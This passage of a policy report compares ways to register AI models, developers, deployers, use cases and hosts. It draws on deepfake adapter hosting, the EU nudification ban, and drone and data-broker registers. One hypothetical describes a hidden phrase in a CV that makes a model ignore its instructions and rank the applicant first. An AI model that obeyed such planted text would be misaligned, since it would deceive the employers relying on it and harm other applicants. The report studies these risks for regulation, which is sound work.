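Payment companies could do this because a host is a business with a bank account. The same pressure would have had little effect on the uploaders, who earned almost nothing. But payment pressure is a crude tool. No legislature decided what Tensor.Art should restrict, and the restriction covered lawful pornography as well as files made to abuse real people.

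The files stayed in circulation after Civitai banned them. Users organised to save copies before the deadline, and by July 2025 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, roughly a tenth of those deleted. The uploaders had given them generic names such as "Test model", so a moderator searching for celebrities' names would not have found them.

Hugging Face could also have found many of them by comparing file hashes. Civitai identifies each file by a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so identical copies have identical hashes. A host with the hashes of deleted files could automatically check every new upload against them. This would miss altered copies and require hosts to share their lists, but it would not depend on what uploaders declare.

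Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions. Hawkins and colleagues read its policy as forbidding any model of a real person who had not consented, but 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly forbade such models. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* contrasts the company's record with an article in which its executives called deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice".

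Some of the demand may have moved to forums. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports a brief rise in posts about such tools in July and August 2025, two months after Civitai's ban, and suggests that users were looking for replacements. The timing fits, but a short rise on one forum could have other causes. Cui and colleagues provide stronger evidence that these tools remain available after a host removes them. Nearly all the sexual model variants in their study were first posted on Hugging Face or Civitai. The original host had deleted 63% of them at least once, but people could still download copies elsewhere.

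Removing files still helps by making them harder for casual users to find, but hosts can do more by acting before publication. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models intended for sexual images of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models for photorealistic pictures of minors on the site. Cui and colleagues conclude that hosts should focus on stopping harmful files before anyone can download them.

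Hosts also run apps, which are easier to check than files because anyone can try them. In June 2026 AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing apps on Hugging Face. It gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a single plain request to undress them, and seven did so (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). In August the group built a prototype that tests apps for this automatically.

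On 30 July, a US senator wrote to Hugging Face about these findings and asked what review the company carried out before a hosted tool became public (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). The senator was asking a host what a licensing authority would ask a developer.

American law gives a host less reason to act on adapters than on images. Under the Take It Down Act of 2025, online services that mainly carry users' content must have a procedure for removing intimate images that people report, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. An adapter is not an image, so a woman who found one made to generate images of her probably could not use this procedure to have it removed.

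### The EU ban on nudification systems

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, added two prohibitions to the AI Act. They cover AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

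The Commission had not proposed either of them. The Council and the Parliament each added a ban in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Earlier that year, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images in eleven days. A register would have added nothing there, since the company that ran Grok was already publicly known.

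The ban applies differently to providers and deployers:

- **Providers** may not supply a system whose purpose is to make such material. They also may not supply a system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it "without requiring significant technical modification", unless they have adequate safeguards. These might include filters, refusal training, monitoring for abuse and a way for people to report problems.
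- **Deployers** break the law only if they use a system in order to make such material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected image generator for ordinary pictures does nothing wrong.

A provider can still offer a tool for making intimate images of consenting adults, but it needs a reliable way to collect and prove their consent. The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). That is more than twice the maximum for failing to register a high-risk system.

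The ban doesn't need a register because it depends on what a system does, which anyone can observe. A victim, a journalist or a rival company can report an app, and officials can then test it, much as AI Forensics did. Officials don't need to have heard of the app before, and its operator can't use a correct register entry as a defense. With a register, officials would first check whether an entry was missing, and for products like these it always would be.

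Officials still have to identify the operator, and each member state must appoint an authority to enforce the ban. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned a week earlier that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for doing so. If the software firm in Ghent had built a nudification app instead of a CV screener, the ban would apply to it, but a complaint might make little progress at first.

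### Someone who shares a file and offers no app

The ban probably does not cover a person who only uploads an adapter, because it prohibits placing an "AI system" on the market, putting one into service or using one. Under the definitions reproduced in the EU AI Act's *Prohibited AI Practices*, a system infers from its input how to generate outputs. An adapter generates nothing by itself, and in the Commission's interpretation even a complete model is not a system on its own. The Act's definition of "placing on the market" mentions general-purpose models as well as systems, but the ban mentions only systems.

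The uploader is also protected because giving files away as a hobby may not count as commercial supply, and because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. That exclusion also puts a classmate who makes a fake nude at home outside the ban. But the European Union left criminal law untouched, so prosecutors may be able to use it against both the uploader and the classmate.

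The opposing argument is that the law's preamble refers to open-source releases when it discusses which corrective measures are reasonable for a provider, so legislators expected the ban to reach beyond apps on a company's own servers. A ready-to-run package containing the base model, the adapter and an interface would very likely count as a system even if its maker gave it away, provided the supply was commercial. A court might also find that someone who published the parts separately, with instructions for combining them, had supplied a system, though that reading stretches the text.

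The responsibility of an image generator's supplier depends on the phrase "significant technical modification", which the law does not define. If loading a small adapter counts as one, the supplier has no duty to guard against it. Otherwise, a company that offers image software in Europe must account for foreseeable adapters, and may have to block known ones or filter the output. The second reading would protect victims better, since loading an adapter takes no technical skill, but it would be hard to apply to open weights because users can remove a filter that runs on their own computers.

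To get the file itself removed, a European official would have to go to the host. Hawkins and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to have notice-and-takedown procedures. A notice works best against clearly illegal content, and the nudification ban does not clearly make an adapter illegal. The official could ask the host to apply its own terms of use, which would remove that copy.

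## Compliance with US registers of drones and data brokers

No government has tried to make hobbyists who publish model files register, so nobody knows how many would comply. American officials have tried something similar with people who fly drones, and four states have tried it with data brokers, companies that trade in the personal data of people they have never dealt with. Drone owners far outnumber data brokers and mostly have no reason to hide, whereas brokers work largely out of public view. Outsiders have estimated how many in each group fail to register.

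### One entry for each hobbyist

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, began registering small drones online in December 2015 because its paper process could not have handled the many cheap drones about to be sold for Christmas. The FAA's *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a report to Congress, describes the rules. The owner of a drone weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds (250 grams to 25 kilograms) gives a name, a postal address and an email address, pays $5, marks the drone with the number the FAA issues, and renews the registration every three years.

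A business must register each drone separately, but a hobbyist registers once and puts the same number on every drone. The FAA wanted a process that suited small, cheap drones, and a low fee so that as many owners as possible would register. It had considered making shops register drones when they sold them, but manufacturers and retailers thought this too onerous. One entry per person was enough for the FAA's main purposes of connecting stray drones to their owners and sending safety information to people who knew little about aviation.

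Several hobbyists sued, and in May 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the registration rule for model aircraft, because a 2012 law had barred the FAA from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The court objected only to the FAA's lack of authority, so Congress could restore the requirement with a new statute, and did so that December in its annual defence act. A regulator that stretched a law on frontier developers to cover people who upload fine-tunes could lose in court for the same reason.

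### How many owners are missing

Congress later ordered a study of compliance from the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that advises government. Its May 2020 report, which the FAA attached to its own, found that the FAA counted registrations but did not track how many owners had failed to register. The academy therefore worked from the FAA's rough estimates:

1. Hobbyists had made about 1.1 million registrations.
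2. Surveys of drone ownership suggested that there were 40% more hobby drones than registrations, a difference of 440,000.
3. About half of the difference came from people who owned several drones under one number.
4. Between a quarter and a half came from people who had not registered, which makes 110,000 to 220,000 drones.

That is about 6% to 11% of the academy's total of 1.94 million hobby and commercial drones. If the estimate is right, drone owners complied with their rules far better than sponsors of American clinical trials complied with their reporting rules.

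The estimate is probably too low, because the FAA assumed that every commercial drone was on the register. It had also estimated that Americans would buy more than 600,000 commercial drones in 2016 alone, yet the register held only about 400,000 in February 2020. Some of the missing drones may never have flown. Manufacturers keep their unit sales secret, so nobody could check. Hobbyists register once for all their drones, which makes registering easy but hides how many each person owns.

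By the end of 2025 hobbyists had made more than 1.66 million registrations, but only about 323,000 were still active, according to the FAA's 2026 forecast of drone numbers. The agency suggests that less active hobbyists are giving up, but its records can't distinguish people who have stopped flying from people who let their registration lapse and kept flying. Its annual survey can't either, because it invites only people on the registers. The number of drones that registered hobbyists fly is also uncertain. The FAA puts it at about 1.6 million, although its own average of three drones per owner would give just under a million.

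### A number that the drone broadcasts

People on the ground can't read a number written on a flying drone, so in January 2021 the FAA issued a rule requiring most drones to broadcast an identity by radio, a system known as Remote ID. *Drones* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the drone sends out a unique identifier with its position, altitude and speed. Drones with built-in Remote ID also send the position of the person flying them. Manufacturers had to include the equipment from September 2022, and the FAA held off enforcing the rule against flyers until March 2024. Owners of older drones can attach a separate module or fly without one at an approved site, such as a club's flying field.

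Hobbyists still register only once, but they must now list the make, model and serial number of each drone with built-in Remote ID. The FAA therefore has a partial list of their aircraft.

By April 2025, a year after enforcement began, owners had recorded Remote ID equipment for 50% of commercial drone registrations and 31% of hobby registrations, according to FAA figures in ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025). ASSURE is a university alliance that does drone research for the FAA. Its researchers think the true shares are higher, because most new drones have the equipment and owners are slow to record it.

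Drone owners seem to have complied with the Remote ID rule mainly by buying newer drones with the equipment built in. Among registrations with Remote ID, 81% of commercial ones and 76% of hobby ones used built-in equipment. Fewer than one in ten of all registrations involved a module that the owner had added.

The broadcasts also show how people fly, which a register cannot. ASSURE's sensors in Indiana and Florida recorded the altitude of 6,037 flights, and more than a fifth went above 400 feet, the general legal limit. However, a sensor detects only drones that broadcast, within a range of about ten miles at most, and the US has no national network of sensors.

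Police also need to match the broadcast to a name quickly. GAO found that local forces knew little about Remote ID and could not search the owner records. They had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who typically replied within 48 hours. Nearly 90% of the flights that ASSURE timed lasted less than 35 minutes, so the answer would usually arrive after the drone had landed. GAO has since closed its recommendation on helping police use Remote ID, after reviewing evidence from April 2026. But in November 2026, Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* reported that authorities still had trouble telling routine flights from careless or hostile ones, even with over a million drones on the register.

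### Data brokers in four states

The United States has no federal definition of a data broker, according to CyberScoop, so states have written their own. Vermont opened its register in 2019, California followed soon afterwards, and Texas and Oregon have had registers since 2024. Brokers must identify themselves to the state and the public.

Nobody knows how many data brokers there are, but with four state registers, an outsider can look for companies that appear in one state and not in another. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse did this with the digital-rights organisation EFF, as described in *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* (2025). In early April 2025 they copied the entries from the four states' registers and an older Californian one. They grouped entries for the same broker, which left 750 distinct brokers, and looked for each one in each state.

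| State | Brokers found | Brokers missing | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 459 | 291 | 39% |
| Vermont | 441 | 309 | 41% |
| Oregon | 275 | 475 | 63% |
| Texas | 226 | 524 | 70% |

Not every missing broker broke the law. A company that trades only in Texans' data doesn't have to register in California, and one that registered in Vermont in 2020 may have left the business. The legal definitions also differ, as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2025) noted in a letter to Oregon's regulator. California and Vermont cover only businesses that "knowingly" collect and sell data, while the Texas definition does not explicitly require a sale. Texas also deletes expired entries, which makes more brokers appear to be missing from its register.

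The method also misses any broker that has never registered anywhere, and those are probably the ones regulators most want to find. The table therefore cannot give a compliance rate, but regulators can use it as a list of several hundred named companies to write to for an explanation.

### Fines and a deletion platform

California has since pursued unregistered brokers more actively. Its privacy agency, CalPrivacy, has acted against several and set up a "strike force" in November 2025 to investigate the industry. The state fines brokers $200 for each day they fail to register. In January 2026 the agency announced a $62,600 fine against the financial-data company S&P Global for going unregistered for 313 days. That is trivial for a company of its size, but because the fine grows daily, a broker that has missed the deadline still has a reason to register.

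On 1 January 2026 California also opened a platform where residents can make one free request for every registered broker to delete their data. The register had 522 entries by June 2025, and few people would have contacted that many companies individually.

The platform gives the public a reason to care whether the register is complete, because requests don't reach unregistered brokers. But it also makes registration more expensive, since registered brokers must process the requests and lose data they could have sold. Honest brokers will probably accept this cost, but it gives dishonest ones more reason to stay off the register, so regulators need the fines as well as the platform.

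### What got people to register

Neither kind of register was tested in a controlled way, so explanations of who complied are partly guesswork. The best evidence is for making registration cheap and quick. More than 1.5 million drone owners registered in a little over four years, although the FAA usually just counselled people it caught without a registration and kept fines for high-profile cases. Data broker registers have much larger gaps despite the threat of fines. Data brokers also have more to lose by registering, so the drone figures show only how well cheap registration works for people who don't mind the government knowing who they are.

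Building compliance into the product also worked, as the spread of built-in Remote ID shows. The academy went further, recommending that manufacturers print a notice about registration on the box and that the FAA explore a software lock that would ground a new drone until its owner confirmed they had registered. The FAA agreed to the notice and rejected the lock. The nearest equivalent in AI is the Chinese app stores' check for a filing number.

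Registration also benefits drone owners, because the FAA sends them warnings about wildfires and other emergencies that close the airspace. California's deletion platform, by contrast, helps the public at the brokers' expense. A register of fine-tuned models could similarly warn its members when someone finds a flaw in their base model. That might persuade a hospital or a small software firm to register, but not somebody who makes deepfake adapters.

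### Where model files differ

Anyone can copy a model file for free, but a second drone has to be bought or built. A single entry per person would work well for the Civitai account that published 975 files, just as it does for a hobbyist who owns five drones. It would not cover the people who downloaded those files, or who altered them and posted them elsewhere.

Model files also have no equivalent of Remote ID. A drone flies in public, where anyone nearby with a receiver can pick up its signal, but a model can run on a private computer without sending anything out. A developer could put a watermark in the weights before release, as a manufacturer builds a transmitter into a drone, but an owner can tamper with either. ASSURE mentions software that switches off drones' built-in altitude limits. Someone who uses it changes one drone, whereas someone who removes a model's watermark can publish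 the altered model for everybody.

It would also be harder to estimate how many people had failed to register. Household surveys gave the FAA a rough total for drones, but few surveys would find a fine-tune on a company's server. The data-broker comparison would be easier to repeat. Once New York's list and the EU database have entries, outsiders could compare them with China's filings to find companies that registered in one place but not another. They would have to allow for large differences between the laws, and they would miss companies that had not registered anywhere.

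Personal data, like model weights, is easy to copy, and a deletion request can't recall what a broker has already sold. But a broker needs customers, so it has to advertise and take payments, which lets investigators find it. Someone who gives away an adapter under a pseudonym doesn't need to do either.

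## Registration by model, developer, deployer, use case or host

Existing laws require registration by model, developer, deployer or use. A site that stores model files could also register in place of the thousands of people who upload to it, because anyone who gives away an adapter needs somewhere to put the file. No government seems to require this yet. The table compares all five designs on the five questions that anyone setting up a register has to answer.

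| Design and nearest case | Who registers? | What triggers the duty? | What does the register record? | What if someone copies or alters the model? | Who would notice a missing entry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** (EU notification) | The model's provider | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | A confidential compute estimate | Only very large modifications create a new duty | The Commission or its scientific panel |
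| **Developer** (New York) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Names, addresses, owners and contacts, but no models | Nothing changes | Journalists, and rivals who share the fees |
| **Deployer** (China's filings) | Whoever runs a public service | Power to influence public opinion | The company, the service and a filing number | Each company that offers the copy needs its own entry | App-store reviewers |
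| **Use case** (EU database) | The system's provider, and public bodies that use it | A listed use, such as recruitment | The company, product and purpose, but no base model | Whoever turns it to a listed use needs an entry | Public bodies, which must not use unregistered systems |
| **Host** (Hugging Face and Civitai, without a legal duty) | The site | Storing other people's models | Accounts, declared parents and file hashes | Hashes reveal identical copies but not altered ones | Researchers who search the sites |

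The last row describes what sites already record and how outsiders have used that information, because there is no law to describe. The deployer row is also approximate. China's rules apply to whoever offers a service to the public, and that company may also have trained the model. The EU's requirement that city councils register before using a high-risk system is a clearer example of registering deployers, but it doesn't cover private ones.

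### One model in five pairs of hands

Suppose a firm in Wuhan with $700 million in revenue trains a language model called Heron using 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and publishes the weights. A volunteer in Brazil posts a quantized copy that runs on a good laptop. A hobbyist in Canada publishes an adapter that makes Heron tell bedtime stories. A start-up in Galway fine-tunes Heron on old job applications, keeps the fine-tuned model on its own servers and sells employers a tool that ranks applicants. A company in Shanghai puts the volunteer's copy and the hobbyist's adapter into a storytelling app for the public.

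Each law covers only its own territory, which makes the designs hard to compare. The next table therefore treats each design as if every country had adopted it, with the actual law's thresholds.

| | Model | Developer | Deployer | Use case | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan firm | Yes | Yes | Only if it also runs a public service | No | In the site's records |
| Volunteer | No | No | No | No | In the site's records |
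| Hobbyist | No | No | No | No | In the site's records |
| Galway start-up | No | No | No, because only employers use the tool | Yes | No |
| Shanghai company | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The start-up might use 10²⁰ FLOP for its fine-tune. The EU's threshold, one-third of Heron's training compute, is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 500,000 times as much, so the start-up does not count as the provider of a new model. A host's records cover three of the five participants, more than any other design covers, but they omit the two companies that make Heron available to people it could harm.

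Suppose researchers discover that an odd phrase makes Heron ignore its instructions. An applicant could hide the phrase in a CV and top the Galway tool's ranking, and a child who typed it into the storytelling app might get very unsuitable content. An official wants to warn everyone who has built on Heron.

With a register of models or developers, she can write to the Wuhan firm, which has probably read the research already. With China's system, she can find the Shanghai company, but she has to guess that its app contains Heron, because the public entry might show only a brand name. With the EU database, she can write to every provider of a recruitment tool and ask what is inside it. The host can list the volunteer and the hobbyist if both named Heron as the parent model.

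If all five registers existed, every participant would be in at least one of them. But the official still could not get from Heron to the Galway tool by searching, or find the employers who bought the tool or the people who run the volunteer's copy at home.

### Six entries a day and two hundred derivatives

China's regulator and its local offices added 357 generative AI filings and app registrations in September and October 2026, or about six a day. The rate was lower in March and April, at about two a day (72 filings and 49 registrations, according to Digital Policy Alert), and MLex's figures give the same average for 2025. Hugging Face was gaining 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, according to a count quoted by Constellation Research. That is 30 to 35 times the autumn rate of filings and registrations, for one family of models on one site.

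How much work registration takes depends mostly on what counts as an entry. Alibaba would need one entry in a register of developers but more than 460 in a register of models with no size threshold, based on the number of open models it told Fortune it had released. The table shows how long other lists would take at six entries a day.

| What the register would list | Entries | Time at six a day |
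|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's own open models | More than 460 | 11 weeks |
| Mainline open language models from all developers | About 1,500 | 8 months |
| Models that account for half of Hugging Face downloads | 2,875 | 16 months |
| Models that account for 99% of downloads | About 44,000 | 20 years |
| Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face, August 2026 | 151,448 | 69 years |

The third row could be much shorter. In its spring 2026 review of the site, Hugging Face (2026) attributed 49.6% of downloads to the 200 most popular models. Longpre and colleagues reported the same percentage for 2,875 models, all those that reached the top 200 in at least one week. Hugging Face probably repeated their result but left out the "in at least one week" condition, so 2,875 is the safer number for planning a register. The fourth row is even less certain, because published counts of rarely downloaded models disagree.

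These figures cover different things. A Chinese filing involves a long self-assessment and official tests, while an upload to Hugging Face can take a few minutes. The last column is therefore a rough guide to the work of reviewing models, but a poor guide to the work of recording them. American drone owners registered at a rate of roughly 1,000 a day because the form was short and officials didn't examine each drone. A similar form could work for Qwen's derivatives, though perhaps not for the 2,500 models of all kinds that people add to Hugging Face every day.

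The figures also compare services in China with model files worldwide. A single derivative may be used in fifty services or none, and the Chinese total omits services that never filed. Covering 99% of downloads would not necessarily cover 99% of the risk.

### Duties on the people who modify models

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with modifications that make a model more dangerous. A government could regulate the people who make the modifications, require the original developer to guard against them, or pass no new regulation and instead issue voluntary guidance and clarify how ordinary negligence law applies.

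The second option suits companies that keep control of their weights, because they can vet and monitor customers, limit how much they fine-tune and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Williams and colleagues accept that many of these measures would be impractical for open models. The Wuhan firm can test before release how easily others could misuse Heron, and can warn people about what it finds, but it cannot cut off the hobbyist.

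Negligence law applies to everyone and needs no register, but it works only after someone has been harmed. An applicant whom the Galway tool wrongly rejected would have to prove, with little access to the evidence, that the start-up had been careless and that this was why they did not get the job.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and including modification risks in any rules for original developers. They would regulate modifiers directly only if evidence of harm built up in spite of these measures. For that stage they sketch a narrow rule, under which someone who modifies a model would have duties only if:

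1. the original model was already regulated; and
2. the modifier had knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way, or had some other reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk.

Other reasons might include a warning from the original developer, a large improvement on dangerous tasks, or heavy use of compute. They suggest setting the compute figure very high at first, perhaps at a tenth of the threshold for original models. If that threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure would be 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10,000 times what the Galway start-up used.

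Modifiers covered by this rule would have to register, stating which model they had changed, how, and what they meant to do with it. They would also have to show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had reduced it. The volunteer, the hobbyist and probably the Galway start-up would have no duties. If the start-up had accidentally weakened Heron's safeguards through fine-tuning, the rule would cover it only once it had reason to believe that this had created an unacceptable risk. Someone who deliberately removed Heron's safety training would have to register immediately.

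However, this last person, like the makers of deepfake add-ons, is the least likely to register. Requiring registration may also create a legal problem. In 1968 the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction for possessing an unregistered firearm because registering it would have required the defendant to incriminate himself. This precedent could become relevant if a government made stripping safeguards a crime in itself.

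One reply is that the rule would let a regulator act against a modifier it had identified, without waiting for the original developer to enforce its licence or for somebody to get hurt. Failure to register is also much easier to prove than intent to cause harm. Some modifiers have honest reasons to remove safeguards, such as security companies that need a model to attack their clients' networks in authorised tests. These companies would register, and officials would learn from them how and why people alter models. The reply is convincing for companies, but the rule would do little about anonymous uploaders.

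Some of the burden would fall on researchers. The rule would cover a doctoral student who strips a model's safety training to study how well it holds up. She could meet the second duty by keeping the altered model on a restricted university machine, which Williams and colleagues allow. Filling in the form would take little work, but demonstrating that a risk is acceptable could take a lot. A sensible regulator would let a university make one submission for all its researchers, much as a drone hobbyist makes one for all their drones.

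The burden would be much heavier under another of Williams and colleagues' example triggers, which would require anyone planning to modify a model above a set compute threshold to register. The Canadian hobbyist would then have to register with the government to make a bedtime-story adapter. Williams and colleagues warn that compliance costs fall hardest on small developers, who may give up or ignore the rule if they think enforcement unlikely. They also think light duties such as registration would help regulators understand modifiers better before deciding whether to demand more. But if most hobbyists ignored the register, it would give officials a misleading picture of them.

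### Duties on large companies

Another approach concentrates on the largest companies and leaves hobbyists alone. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to companies based on their characteristics as companies, whatever models they release. For example, it could cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to this year.

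They argue partly that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in a vetoed Californian bill but outperformed many frontier models at coding. Training compute is also hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or compute used to generate synthetic training data, and two states might decide differently.

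They also point out that a law on models must define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so a strict definition would require paperwork for trivial changes, while a loose one would miss important changes. A law on companies can require regular disclosures about everything a company is training, storing or offering, however the company divides it into models. It can also cover dangers that don't come from any one model, such as theft of a training method or sabotage by an employee.

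A spending test would cover a start-up with billions from investors and no sales, which New York's law exempts, once it had spent $1 billion on research. But it would not cover the Wuhan firm unless the firm spent more than its entire revenue on research. New York's $500 million revenue test would require the firm to file if offering Heron for download in the state counts as deployment.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. They answer that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that evasion would be conspicuous among so few companies. The second, which worries them more, is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier. They reply that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks, so a law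 on those companies would remain necessary even if it were no longer enough. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for everything behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in protecting infrastructure, and doubt that restrictions on using or possessing models would work for long without international coordination.

They are right to acknowledge the exception, but open weights make it very large. The kind of law they propose would cover no one in the Heron example except perhaps the Wuhan firm. A list of big spenders is a sound basis for regulating them, but it is little help in finding anyone else.

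The list may also matter less if free models undercut the companies on it. Ball later argued that open weights could eliminate the investment needed to reach the frontier. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that this contradicts Ball's view that the frontier remains steep and valuable, because customers who want the best models will keep paying for them. If that is right, the list will keep its value for some time.

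Ball and Ramakrishnan also criticize regulating by use. They cite a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that affects decisions about jobs, loans and other services. It defined a decision so broadly that a small firm advertising a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the site's algorithm. The EU's list of high-risk uses is much narrower, and registering takes less work than an impact assessment. But they also argue that companies using a model usually can't detect flaws that arose during its training, and this applies to the Galway start-up. An official can find the start-up through its entry for a recruitment tool, but the start-up had no practical way to discover Heron's odd phrase and may not be able to remove it.

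### Controls at chokepoints

In 2026 the debate turned to chokepoints, the places that most copies or users of a model must pass through. Khawam (2026) argues that export controls on published weights can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints" (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, on the legal site Lawfare).

The developer of a closed model is an obvious chokepoint. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its Claude models to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nobody could have switched off Heron after its release. The developer of an open model is a chokepoint too, but only before release. According to Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*,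 Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of Chinese companies' most advanced models.

After a model's release, the remaining candidates for registration are hosts, cloud companies and large buyers. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the government should test open models as it does closed ones and ban those that fail. He argues that people would have to get a banned model from a site like Hugging Face or run it on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach.

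MacCarthy's critics object that people around the world copy weights within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers. He compares this to the claim that gun bans disarm only the law-abiding, and answers that governments outlaw many things that criminals still do. In his view, a ban would push dangerous models onto the dark web, where ordinary users would not bother to look. He accepts that facilities abroad are a gap, and hopes that talks with China will narrow it.

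Determined people could still get the deepfake add-ons that Civitai had banned. But a start-up that needs customers and insurance would be very unlikely to build its product on a banned file from a forum.

MacCarthy overstates how much everyone depends on American companies. Alibaba runs its own distribution site, and the volunteer quantized the model so that it could run on a laptop. Chokepoints therefore work best for the largest models, which few people can run without renting servers, and worst for small ones.

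An American ban on downloads might not be lawful. Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through the government's own purchasing. In December 2025, for example, the annual defence act ordered the removal of DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days. To comply fully, officials would need to know which of their systems contain a DeepSeek derivative under another name. Purchasing rules therefore create a need for the lineage records that existing registers omit, but only inside government.

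Identity checks threaten hobbyists and researchers most. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that export controls on open models would force developers to identify their users, "destroying the core of open access", while doing little about domestic misuse. A student in Lagos can now download Heron without asking anyone, and would lose that freedom if the host had to approve each user. This is a strong objection to checking people who download models, but a weaker one to keeping records on uploads, which are already public and involve far fewer people.

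### Hosts and cloud companies as registrants

Williams and colleagues leave open whether hosts should be regulated. The founder of Drupal, writing on dri.es, would make distributors responsible for the provenance and integrity of the files they carry, on the principle that each party should be responsible for what it controls. A repository controls what it displays about a model's origin, which security checks it runs on files, and who can access them.

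A register of hosts could be short, with perhaps a few dozen companies, and an authority could attach duties to each entry. These duties could follow the example of European food law. Williams and colleagues describe its rule of "one step back – one step forward", under which every food business must be able to name who supplied each product and which businesses received it. An inspector who finds an allergen in a sauce can use these records to trace the ingredient responsible back to its source and forward to every other product that contains it.

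The backward step is fairly easy for a host. It could refuse to publish a model until the uploader had named its parent or declared that it had none. Software could then compare the weights with those of the declared parent and flag any mismatch. The Canadian hobbyist would only have to fill in a field that Hugging Face already offers. An uploader could still falsely declare that a model had no parent, but that would give the host a clear reason to remove the file, which an empty optional field does not.

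The forward step would mean recording who downloads each model, which is the identity check that Just Security objects to. A host could instead make it voluntary by letting anyone who downloads Heron leave an email address to hear about serious flaws. The Galway start-up would have good reason to do so.

The host could ask for legal names only where payment is involved, so hobbyists would not have to give theirs. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online marketplaces to collect traders' names and contact details before letting them sell to consumers.

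Uploaders who dislike a host's rules can move to a host in another country. Sites with millions of existing models would have to either track down old uploaders, many of whom have lost interest, or exempt everything already published. A small academic archive would struggle with the same duties as Hugging Face, so a law would need a size threshold, and some files would move to sites below it.

Liability would also affect hosts very differently from a record-keeping requirement. Sharma reports that the Trump administration was considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A host facing lawsuits over Qwen would probably delete all of Qwen's derivatives, including those made by American students and hospitals. Requiring only accurate records would not give hosts that incentive.

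The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has already set up something like a private register of hosts. According to Sharma, the licence for Kimi K3, an open-weight model it released in July 2026, requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with the company. If they respect the licence, Moonshot AI should know which big companies serve its model to others. It presumably wrote the clause for revenue, but a regulator with power over the company could ask for a list of these hosts. American officials might have to ask the hosting businesses instead.

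Some cloud companies let customers choose from several models and send requests to the one they pick, as Amazon does with Bedrock. The company then knows which customers use which model, so it could forward a warning about Heron to every affected customer the same day without giving the government a list of names.

Other hosts only rent out computers. If the Galway start-up ran its fine-tune on a rented server, the cloud company would know the start-up's name and how much hardware it used, but not which model was running. To find out, it would have to inspect customers' files, which would be a serious intrusion and expose trade secrets and personal data. That is hard to justify for a register, and inspections would still miss models small enough to run on a laptop.

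### Combining the designs

A government could combine these designs by registering the largest developers and the providers of high-risk systems, and relying on hosts to keep records of the many people in between. The Wuhan firm would then be on the list of developers, and the Galway start-up would be in the database of high-risk uses. The host would have records of the volunteer and the hobbyist, and hobbyists would not have to deal with the government.

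A register of high-risk uses would omit the Shanghai company, because a storytelling app is not a high-risk use. China's register would include it. Other countries could rely on app stores to ask for the name of the base model before listing such apps, as Chinese stores check for a filing number.

The combination would still not help the official with the warning about Heron unless the records were linked. The simplest way to link them is to add a field to the database of high-risk uses for the base model and the page it was downloaded from. The official could then ask the host for Heron's declared descendants, search the database for Heron and each of them, and write to the Galway start-up that afternoon. The start-up would only have to fill in one more line on a form it already has to complete. Some companies would call their choice of model a trade secret, but the authority could hide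 the field from the public, as the EU database already does with police entries.

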